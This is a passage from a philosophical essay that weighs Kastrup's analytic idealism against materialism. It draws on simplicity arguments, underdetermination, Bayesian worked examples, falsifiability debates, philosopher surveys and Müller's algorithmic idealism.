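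An idealist might reply that principles don't count because they aren't things, but Finocchiaro (2020) gives a reason to doubt this. He argues that reducing the kinds of thing in a theory is plausibly just one way of reducing the basic terms needed to state it, and that metaphysicians should give the number of terms more weight than they do. Kastrup's theory has a single kind of thing, but by that measure the terms "dissociation" and "impingement" count too.

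### Whether simplicity is a sign of truth

Even if one theory were clearly the simplest, that would be a reason to believe it only if simple theories tend to be true. Scientists can often test the simpler theory against new observations, but metaphysicians usually can't, and many philosophers doubt that Occam's razor works without such tests.

Huemer (2009), in *When Is Parsimony a Virtue?*, starts with a lamp and a computer that go off at the same moment. A power cut is a simpler explanation than a burnt-out bulb and a separate computer crash. It is also a better one, because two unconnected faults would be unlikely to happen together. If each was equally likely to happen in any minute of a four-hour evening, they would fall in the same minute only once in 240 times.

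Suppose instead the person comes home after six months away and finds both off. A power cut is still the simpler explanation, but it would have to be happening just as they walked in, so two separate faults are more likely. Huemer argues that simplicity is irrelevant here. It mattered in the first case because the simpler explanation made a more precise prediction that came true.

Huemer then asks whether materialists make sharper predictions than dualists, and concludes that they don't. Whatever brain process researchers find accompanies pain, a dualist can propose a law linking the two, a materialist can say the process is the pain, and Kastrup can say it is what pain looks like. Huemer also considers other reasons for trusting simplicity and finds that none carries over to philosophy. One is simplicity's record in science, but philosophers can't point to a long list of simple theories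 that turned out to be right.

Bradley (2017), in *Philosophers should prefer simpler theories*, replies that Huemer has picked the wrong evidence. The relevant evidence is that pain goes with some particular brain process, whichever one it is. Materialists who identify each kind of experience with a kind of brain process would have been wrong if pain had gone with no particular process, but dualists could have accepted that result. The match between pain and a brain process therefore favours these materialists.

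Kastrup does as well as these materialists on this test if he also expects experiences to match brain activity. If he instead keeps the prediction he made to Novella, that some experiences have no matching brain activity, a thorough match would favour materialists over him.

Bradley also argues by counting possible theories. If four kinds of substance are possible, four theories posit exactly one kind and six posit exactly two. Someone who considers a one-kind world and a two-kind world equally likely, and ignores other possibilities, should give each one-kind theory a probability of 1/8 and each two-kind theory 1/12. This makes idealism more probable than dualism, but materialism gets the same 1/8.

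Others are less hopeful than Bradley. In *Ockham's Razors* (2015), the philosopher Elliott Sober discusses the idea that philosophers should judge their theories by the same criteria as natural scientists. He finds many philosophical appeals to simplicity that fall short of the justified ones in science and relatively few that don't, though Marc Lange describes him as more cautious than Huemer. In *The Perils of Parsimony* (2018), Roche denies that the simpler of two theories is more probable, even when other things are equal.

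Bueno and Shalkowski, in *Troubles with Theoretical Virtues*, argue that virtues such as simplicity give us no reason to believe anything in metaphysics. They complain that people often assume a theory is true in order to show that it has such a virtue. Kastrup's image of the two Earths comes close to this, since materialism adds a second Earth only if it is false.

The latest criticism, from McIntyre's *Parsimony and Overfitting* (2026), concerns errors in the data. Scientific measurements contain random errors. A curve that passes through all ten measurements in a set fits the errors as well as the trend, so a straight line that misses most of them may predict the eleventh better. McIntyre argues that philosophical data contain little random error. Unreliable intuitions usually result from systematic bias, and choosing a simpler theory doesn't correct for that.

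One of Kastrup's starting points is the conviction that no physical account could capture what coffee tastes like. If that conviction is a bias, as illusionists think, the simplest theory consistent with it will still be wrong. Even if Brenner (2023) is right to defend the analogy between science and metaphysics, people still have to decide what to count.

Kastrup says that assessing a metaphysical theory ends in "an educated judgment call", never a definite yes or no. His example is the hypothesis that a Flying Spaghetti Monster decides every random quantum event, which is easy to reject because it adds a monster and explains nothing. Idealism is harder to judge. It has only one basic kind of thing, the fewest any theory can have, but materialists can claim the same number and need fewer principles to get from there to private minds and a perceived world. Kastrup, however, doesn't have to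 explain how experience could come from matter. Whether that advantage outweighs the extra principles depends on how serious the hard problem is, which Occam's razor can't settle.

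## Can evidence or probability settle the question?

A cup of coffee tastes the same whether analytic idealism or materialism is true. Philosophers call it underdetermination when the same evidence fits two or more rival theories equally well. If all other experiences also fit the rival theories equally well, a four-step argument leads to a discouraging conclusion.

1. All evidence comes to people as experience.
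2. Materialists, panpsychists and idealists can each build their theory so that it predicts the same experiences.
3. So experience can't choose between the theories.
4. Any probability that someone gives to one of them therefore rests on an assumption about what lies outside experience.

In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), David Hume asked whether external objects cause people's perceptions. He said that experience should settle this, as it does other questions of fact, but that here "experience is, and must be entirely silent". His reason applies to probability too. People learn that smoke makes a fire likely because they have seen the two together. Nobody has observed a perception together with the unperceived thing behind it, so nobody can have learned how likely one makes the other.

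In 1928, Rudolf Carnap drew the stronger conclusion that the dispute between realists and idealists has no content. He imagined a realist and an idealist geographer who travel to Africa to find out whether a legendary mountain exists. They will agree on whether it is there and how high it is, and disagree only about whether it is real apart from anyone's mind, on which no observation bears. Carnap's conclusion goes too far, since idealists and materialists still disagree about whether anything was felt before there was life.

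*Idealist implications of contemporary science* describes Hoffman's interface theory as leaving the world behind perception "radically and inescapably underdetermined", and explains that speaking of probabilities there requires a collection of possible events that includes the opposite of each event and the combination of any two. Hoffman and his colleagues sometimes assume that the states of the world come with such a collection. Elsewhere they derive it from people's experiences, which assumes less.

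Experience alone doesn't determine the probability that the world is mental. Suppose that someone either sees a cup or doesn't, and that the world has four possible states. It is material or mental, and in each case it either does or doesn't contain whatever makes people see a cup. If the person sees a cup 70 per cent of the time, the two states that lead to seeing a cup have a combined probability of 0.7. But nothing the person sees separates the mental states from the material ones, so experience gives the two mental states no combined probability. It could be anything from 0 to 1 without changing the 0.7, and fixing it requires a figure that doesn't come from experience.

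Kastrup accepts the start of the argument, as his answer to Johnson's kick shows. In his reply to the commentaries on his paper about mind and matter, he also granted that all serious metaphysical theories are "mostly consistent with science", although they contradict one another. But he thinks physics and neuroscience fit idealism better than materialism, and he doesn't conclude that evidence is useless for choosing between theories or that no theory can have a probability.

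### Vickers, Kastrup and falsifiability

The philosopher of science Peter Vickers commented on the dispute between Kastrup and Goff in *Idealism, panpsychism and science* (December 2020). He places evidence on a spectrum from "fully scientific" to "fully philosophical", with a large grey area between. Experiments on the cause of an illness lie near the scientific end, and arguments for idealism and panpsychism, such as appeals to simplicity, lie near the philosophical end. Vickers says that evidence of the philosophical kind has never definitively established a fact, so he thinks Kastrup and Goff exaggerate when they say that people *ought* to believe their theories.

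Vickers also objects to how Kastrup presents quantum physics. In 2019 Kastrup wrote that physicists had verified the relational interpretation, but Vickers correctly points out that its rivals fit the same results. Vickers is wrong, however, to call spontaneous collapse, Bohm's theory and many worlds the three most popular interpretations. In *Nature*'s later poll, each trailed the Copenhagen interpretation by a wide margin.

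A week later, in *A strange perspective on the practice of science*, Kastrup replied that a theory of mind is metaphysics, so "of course it is not scientific; by definition". A longer extract in Mind Matters News' *Must Science Be Materialist in Principle?* (2021) gives his reason, which is that scientists study how nature behaves, while metaphysicians make tentative claims about what nature is. He added that if Vickers's complaint counts against idealism, it also counts against materialism.

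Vickers had already written that no fully scientific evidence favours materialism, and that scientists who endorse it are acting as philosophers. He suggested that Goff could argue that panpsychism is no less likely than materialism. He and Kastrup still disagree about how much philosophical arguments can justify. Vickers thinks these arguments have limited power to persuade, because philosophers have moved from one theory of mind to another without settling on any. That record is a good reason for modesty, though it doesn't show that every argument is equally weak.

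Critics often put the complaint in the terms of Karl Popper, who held that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. "All swans are white" is falsifiable because one black swan would refute it. When Kastrup called idealism falsifiable in 2017, he meant only that people should give it up if it can't explain the known facts.

That is a fair demand, but it differs from Popper's. Everyone already knew these facts, so idealists don't risk being contradicted by an observation. They risk only that their explanation will turn out to be a bad one, as with any philosophical theory.

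Kastrup (2024) takes a different view in *Response to Rupert Sheldrake's criticisms of Analytic Idealism*. Quoting his own recent book, he tells Sheldrake, a biologist, that Popper meant his falsifiability test for theories that predict how nature behaves. He proposes judging theories about what nature is by their logical consistency, coherence, parsimony, explanatory power and agreement with established science. Falsifiability then matters to these theories only indirectly, through the science they have to agree with.

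Later in the same passage, he says that cases in which brain function falls and experience grows richer are "the black swans that disprove Physicalism". If an observation can disprove materialism, then a metaphysical theory can be falsifiable in much the way Popper described, and we can ask what observation would disprove idealism. Kastrup leaves little room for one. He says that brain activity is an image of experience and that images can be incomplete, so his theory is compatible with either a close or a poor match between the two. The cases don't disprove materialism either, because later brain studies found organised changes that accompany the richer experiences.

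### Three calculations with Bayes's rule

Evidence can favour one theory over another without proving or refuting either. Bayes's rule gives the strength of this support. It uses each theory's prior probability, which is how probable the theory is before the evidence is considered, and its likelihood, which is how probable the evidence is if the theory is true.

probability of a theory after the evidence = (prior probability × likelihood) ÷ total

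The total is the sum of prior times likelihood over all the theories considered, and dividing by it makes the results add up to 1.

Suppose someone gives materialism a prior probability of 0.6, idealism 0.3 and panpsychism 0.1, and then has an experience with a probability of 0.2 under each theory.

| Theory | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Materialism | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.6 |
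| Idealism | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.3 |
| Panpsychism | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.1 |

The products add up to 0.2, and dividing each by 0.2 gives the person's prior probabilities again. The same would happen if the likelihoods were all 0.9 or all one in a billion. A lifetime of such experiences would leave the probabilities unchanged, as the four-step argument implies.

The likelihoods might not be equal, however. Carrier thinks that the order of nature counts against idealism, because a world made of mind could easily have been disorderly. Suppose that 1 in 10 material worlds is as orderly as this one, but only 1 in 1,000 mental worlds is. The order people observe is then 100 times as probable on materialism as on idealism. Someone who began by thinking the two equally probable, and considered no other theory, should then give materialism a probability of 99 per cent. If the figures are reversed,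 idealism gets 99 per cent.

An idealist might answer that the theory describes a mental world with exactly the laws of physics, in which order is certain. But then the idealist has to say how probable that version was beforehand. If only 1 mental world in 1,000 is orderly, the orderly version starts with a thousandth of idealism's total probability. The result is again 100 to 1, so building a theory to fit the evidence doesn't by itself improve its odds.

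The argument's weak point is that its figures are invented, since nobody has observed a sample of material worlds and counted the orderly ones. Assigning equal probability to all possible worlds does not work either. If the strength of gravity could have had any value, however large, and every range of the same width had the same probability, the probabilities would add up to zero or infinity instead of 1.

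Carrier can instead assume that a cosmic mind would be as disorderly as human minds. But this assumption concerns what lies outside experience, and Kastrup rejects it.

The principle of indifference is an old way to set prior probabilities. It gives every possibility the same probability when there is no reason to prefer any. If the possibilities are materialism, dualism, panpsychism and idealism, each gets a quarter. But Chalmers distinguishes micro, macro and cosmic forms of idealism. If each form counts as a separate theory, there are six theories with a probability of one sixth each, and the probability of idealism as a whole rises from a quarter to a half without any new evidence.

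Dividing idealism's quarter among its three forms seems fairer, but it assumes that the fourfold list was the right place to begin. Someone could instead ask first whether consciousness is basic, give yes and no a half each, and then divide the "yes" half equally among dualism, panpsychism and idealism. Materialism then gets a half and idealism a sixth. Bradley's method of counting kinds of substance gave idealism an eighth. All these figures come from treating possibilities evenly, and they differ only because people listed the possibilities differently.

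The list of theories is also incomplete. Vickers praises Goff for saying that there is "a good chance" that no current theory of consciousness is correct. We should assign some probability to that possibility, but nobody can work out how likely the taste of coffee would be under a theory that nobody has thought of.

### Where the theories might predict different experiences

The second step of the argument would fail if materialism and idealism led people to expect different evidence. Kastrup mentions several possible differences. If people's minds are separate only because of dissociation, he finds it "entirely conceivable" that whatever weakens the dissociation could produce telepathy or clairvoyance. He also thinks idealism gives researchers a reason to look for psychological treatments for bodily illness and could explain the placebo effect.

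The placebo effect is poor evidence for either side. Most materialists think that a patient's expectations are states of the brain, which is connected to the rest of the body by nerves and hormones, so the effect should not surprise them. Discovering telepathy would be stronger evidence. If telepathy had a probability of 20 per cent under idealism and 1 per cent under materialism, which would need some unknown signal to explain it, its discovery would favour idealism by 20 to 1. If a search capable of detecting telepathy found nothing, the result would favour materialism by only 99 to 80, or about 1.2 to 1. It would not count against a version of idealism in which dissociation never weakens enough to allow telepathy. Experiments could therefore strengthen or weaken some versions of idealism while leaving others untested.

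Death seems to offer the clearest difference between the theories, especially since Kastrup now holds that an alter's lifetime of memories and insights passes into the wider mind of nature. John Hick argued in 1960 that some religious claims could be verified after death but never refuted, since nobody would be left to notice that they were false. Kastrup's claim is similar, except that the person would no longer exist as a separate subject, and cosmic consciousness, on his account, doesn't know that it is having experiences. It might therefore acquire the person's memories without realising that anything had been confirmed.

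### Objections to the four-step argument

The argument applies to much more than theories of mind and matter. Nobody has experienced another person's pain, and a world in which other people behaved as they do but felt nothing would look the same. Bertrand Russell pointed out in 1921 that the world might have begun five minutes ago, with people who seemed to remember an earlier past. In a commentary printed with Kastrup's paper, Chris Fields similarly notes that a memory is a present experience marked as past, and that people infer the past itself. Physicists have no direct experience of electrons either. If the argument rules out assigning a probability to idealism, it seems to rule out justified belief in the past as well.

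Defenders of the argument can reply that the belief that yesterday happened does rest on assumptions, but that materialists, panpsychists and idealists all share them, so they can't favour one theory over the others. Belief in electrons has extra support, because physicists who assumed that electrons exist made predictions that observations later confirmed. Neither the claim that electrons are nonmental nor the claim that they are the appearance of something mental has added any such predictions.

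This is a good reply for the past and for electrons. It is less satisfying for other minds, since the claim that a neighbour feels pain also adds nothing to predictions of how the neighbour will behave. People believe it because the neighbour resembles them in body and history, and each of them knows one such body from the inside. That is a reasonable extension from a single case, and Eddington's argument for panpsychism takes a much longer step of the same kind by extending the case to the rest of matter. So the argument about probability shows only that a probability needs some assumption about what lies outside experience, and can't show that all such assumptions are equally arbitrary.

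We can also rule out theories by reasoning alone. In another commentary on Kastrup's paper, Sebastian Kletzl recalls that Gottlob Frege's foundations for arithmetic collapsed when Russell found a contradiction in them. If Coleman is right that small subjects can't combine, panpsychism in its usual form is impossible. If four theories each started with a probability of a quarter, ruling out panpsychism would raise the other three to a third each.

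Defenders can accept this, because they are talking about theories that survive such criticism. But nobody has found a contradiction in any of the main theories that the theory's own supporters accept as one. Someone who thought Coleman's argument had a 30 per cent chance of being sound would lower panpsychism's share from 25 to about 19 per cent. This reasoning is sensible, and it bases a probability on an argument instead of an observation, but the 30 per cent is a judgement about which philosophers differ.

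Many Bayesians would deny that a prior probability needs a justification. In the 1920s and 1930s, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti treated probabilities as a person's degrees of confidence, which must be consistent with one another but can otherwise start at any value. On most questions, the starting point soon stops mattering. Suppose one person gives odds of 10 to 1 that a coin is biased to land heads 80 per cent of the time, and another gives odds of 10 to 1 that it is fair. They toss it 20 times and get 16 heads, a result about 47 times as probable with the biased coin. The first person is now more than 99 per cent sure that the coin is biased, and the second has gone from 9 per cent sure to 83 per cent.

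Two people who start with different probabilities for idealism will never move closer if each experience is equally probable under every theory. Their probabilities describe how confident they are, but neither person's confidence is a reason for the other to change. De Finetti explained degrees of confidence through the bets a person would accept, but nobody could ever settle a bet on idealism. Philosophers who want a prior that others should share usually appeal to simplicity, which has its own difficulties when there are no new observations to test it.

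Finally, the argument counts equally against matter and cosmic consciousness, because both lie outside every person's experience. It may still look like support for idealism because it begins with experience. Kastrup replies that his inference is the more modest one, which brings back the dispute about simplicity.

Some mystics and meditators say they have experienced universal consciousness directly, and this may be an idealist's best reply. But a materialist would say that a brain in an unusual state can produce an experience of boundless unity. The experience would be the same whether or not anything boundless was there. All evidence comes through experience, but this doesn't imply that the world consists of experience.

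### Lasting doubt and the opinions of philosophers

In *The Weirdness of the World* (2024), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel reaches a related conclusion without claiming that all the theories predict the same experiences. He argues that every well-developed theory of mind and matter has consequences that most people would find bizarre, and that none has enough support to compel belief despite them. Idealists, for example, deny that matter exists apart from mind. On one reading of Kastrup's theory, a person drinking coffee is also tasting the tea that someone else is drinking across the table.

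Materialism also has strange consequences, according to Schwitzgebel, who argued in 2015 that if it is true, the United States is probably conscious. Materialists usually think rabbits are conscious, and would think the same of intelligent aliens with very different bodies, because of how they process information and respond to their surroundings. The United States has hundreds of millions of people exchanging information, and as a whole it guards its borders and responds to threats. A materialist can look for a rule that excludes it, but the rule is likely to have some other strange consequence.

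Schwitzgebel argues that common sense can't decide between the theories, because each violates it somewhere. He adds that scientific experiments don't bear directly enough on the question and that philosophers disagree about how to weigh theoretical virtues such as simplicity. So he recommends spreading one's confidence over several theories. Unlike the four-step argument, this approach allows rough probabilities, as long as nobody takes them too seriously.

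Schwitzgebel may be underestimating future science. In 1835 Auguste Comte declared that nobody would ever know the chemical composition of the stars, but within thirty years astronomers were working it out from starlight. They could do this because a star's chemistry affects the light it gives off. Schwitzgebel's doubt will last if the inner nature of matter has no comparable observable effect, but if it has one, his case depends only on nobody having found it yet.

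Expert opinion might supply a probability if arguments and experiments don't. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, surveyed 931 philosophers in 2009 and 1,785 in 2020. The table shows what percentage accepted or leaned towards some of the answers.

| Question | Answer | 2009 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind | Physicalism | 56 | 52 |
| Mind | Non-physicalism | 27 | 32 |
| External world | Non-sceptical realism | 82 | 80 |
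| External world | Idealism | 4 | 7 |

The 2020 survey covered a broader group of philosophers, so the differences need not mean that anyone changed their mind. It also asked about consciousness in more detail. About 33 per cent favoured functionalism, 22 per cent dualism and 8 per cent panpsychism. About 62 per cent thought there is a hard problem of consciousness, so many who favour physicalism must think it faces this problem.

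The question about the external world didn't suit Kastrup's view because it offered idealism, scepticism and non-sceptical realism as alternatives. He is an idealist who believes in a world outside people's minds, so he could have chosen either idealism or realism. Chalmers, who ran the surveys with David Bourget, accepts blame for the wording but doubts that a better question would have raised the 2009 figure much.

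The 7 per cent measures idealism's popularity, not the probability that it is true. When forecasters give a 70 per cent chance of rain, people can check whether it rains on about 70 per cent of such days, but philosophers have no such record on the mind-body problem. Popularity can also reflect who enters a field. In 2009 about 15 per cent of all the philosophers surveyed favoured theism, but 72 per cent of the philosophers of religion did, probably in part because religious people are more likely to choose that subject. Popularity also changes with fashion, and a survey of British philosophers around 1890 would have found many more idealists.

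A more basic objection is that, under Bayes's rule, a survey is evidence for idealism only if philosophers would answer differently in a mental world than in a material one. If the two worlds gave them the same experiences, and they formed their opinions from those experiences, the same 7 per cent would choose idealism in both. Their answers would carry more weight if they came from good judgement about which theories are coherent, because that judgement doesn't depend on telling the worlds apart by experience. So the surveys may indicate how strong the conceptual arguments seem to people who have studied them, but they can't be used as a probability that idealism is true.

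### Müller's probabilities for future experiences

In *Algorithmic Idealism*, Markus Müller (2026), a physicist in Vienna, proposes assigning probabilities to what a person will experience next rather than to claims about what the world is like. He notes that quantum physicists already work this way. They disagree about what a particle is doing before they measure it, but they agree on the probability of each result. In the 2024 version of the paper, Müller calls the question about the next experience "epistemically more modest" than the question about the world.

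Müller illustrates the difference with a dying patient in 2048 who has paid a company to scan his brain and run a simulation of him after his death. The patient asks whether he will wake up in the simulation. His doctor replies that there is nothing to ask, because the patient already knows all the facts, namely that there is a human being now and there will be a computer running a program later. Müller thinks the patient's question is real and that these facts don't answer it. Watching other patients go through the procedure wouldn't help, since each simulated person would report having woken up whether or not the original patient had.

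Müller's answer relies on universal induction, a mathematical method for predicting how a sequence will continue. It gives a weight to every computer program that would have produced the observations so far, and halves that weight for each extra binary digit in the program's length. Suppose two programs fit a person's past observations, one 20 digits long and the other 30. The shorter has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the weight of the longer. If they were the only candidates and disagreed about what comes next, the shorter program's prediction would have a probability of 99.9 per cent.

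The method shares one problem with prior probabilities for whole theories. A program's length depends on the programming language, so a different choice of language would change the weights. For ordinary predictions, the choice matters less as observations accumulate, just as the two people tossing the coin came to agree, but for a question that arises only once, such as the patient's, there are no further observations to correct a bad choice.

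Müller reports that, on his approach, an observer will typically have experiences *as if* there were an external world with simple, probabilistic laws, whereas most people simply assume that such a world exists. He considers this an answer to the most serious objection to idealism, although he says his view isn't really a form of idealism, because it starts from a "self" that he describes in terms of information, with no direct connection to consciousness. A materialist and an idealist could both use his approach to predict ordinary observations.

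The approach also implies that shutting down a simulation doesn't generally end the existence of those inside. Nobody outside could check this prediction. Müller replies that one theory should cover both the experiences that people can check together and those that only one person could ever have, so the theory's success with the first kind supports its implications about the second. He sums this up as "Just assume that universal induction would in principle work in all regimes".

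Physicists reason in a similar way when they trust general relativity about the inside of a black hole. But another rule could say that universal induction works until a person dies, or until someone switches off the simulation, and that no experience follows. This rule makes the same predictions as Müller's wherever people can check them together, so successful predictions support both rules equally. Müller can object that the other rule adds an arbitrary exception and that his is simpler. The patient would then have to decide whether the simplicity of Müller's rule is a reason to expect to wake up.
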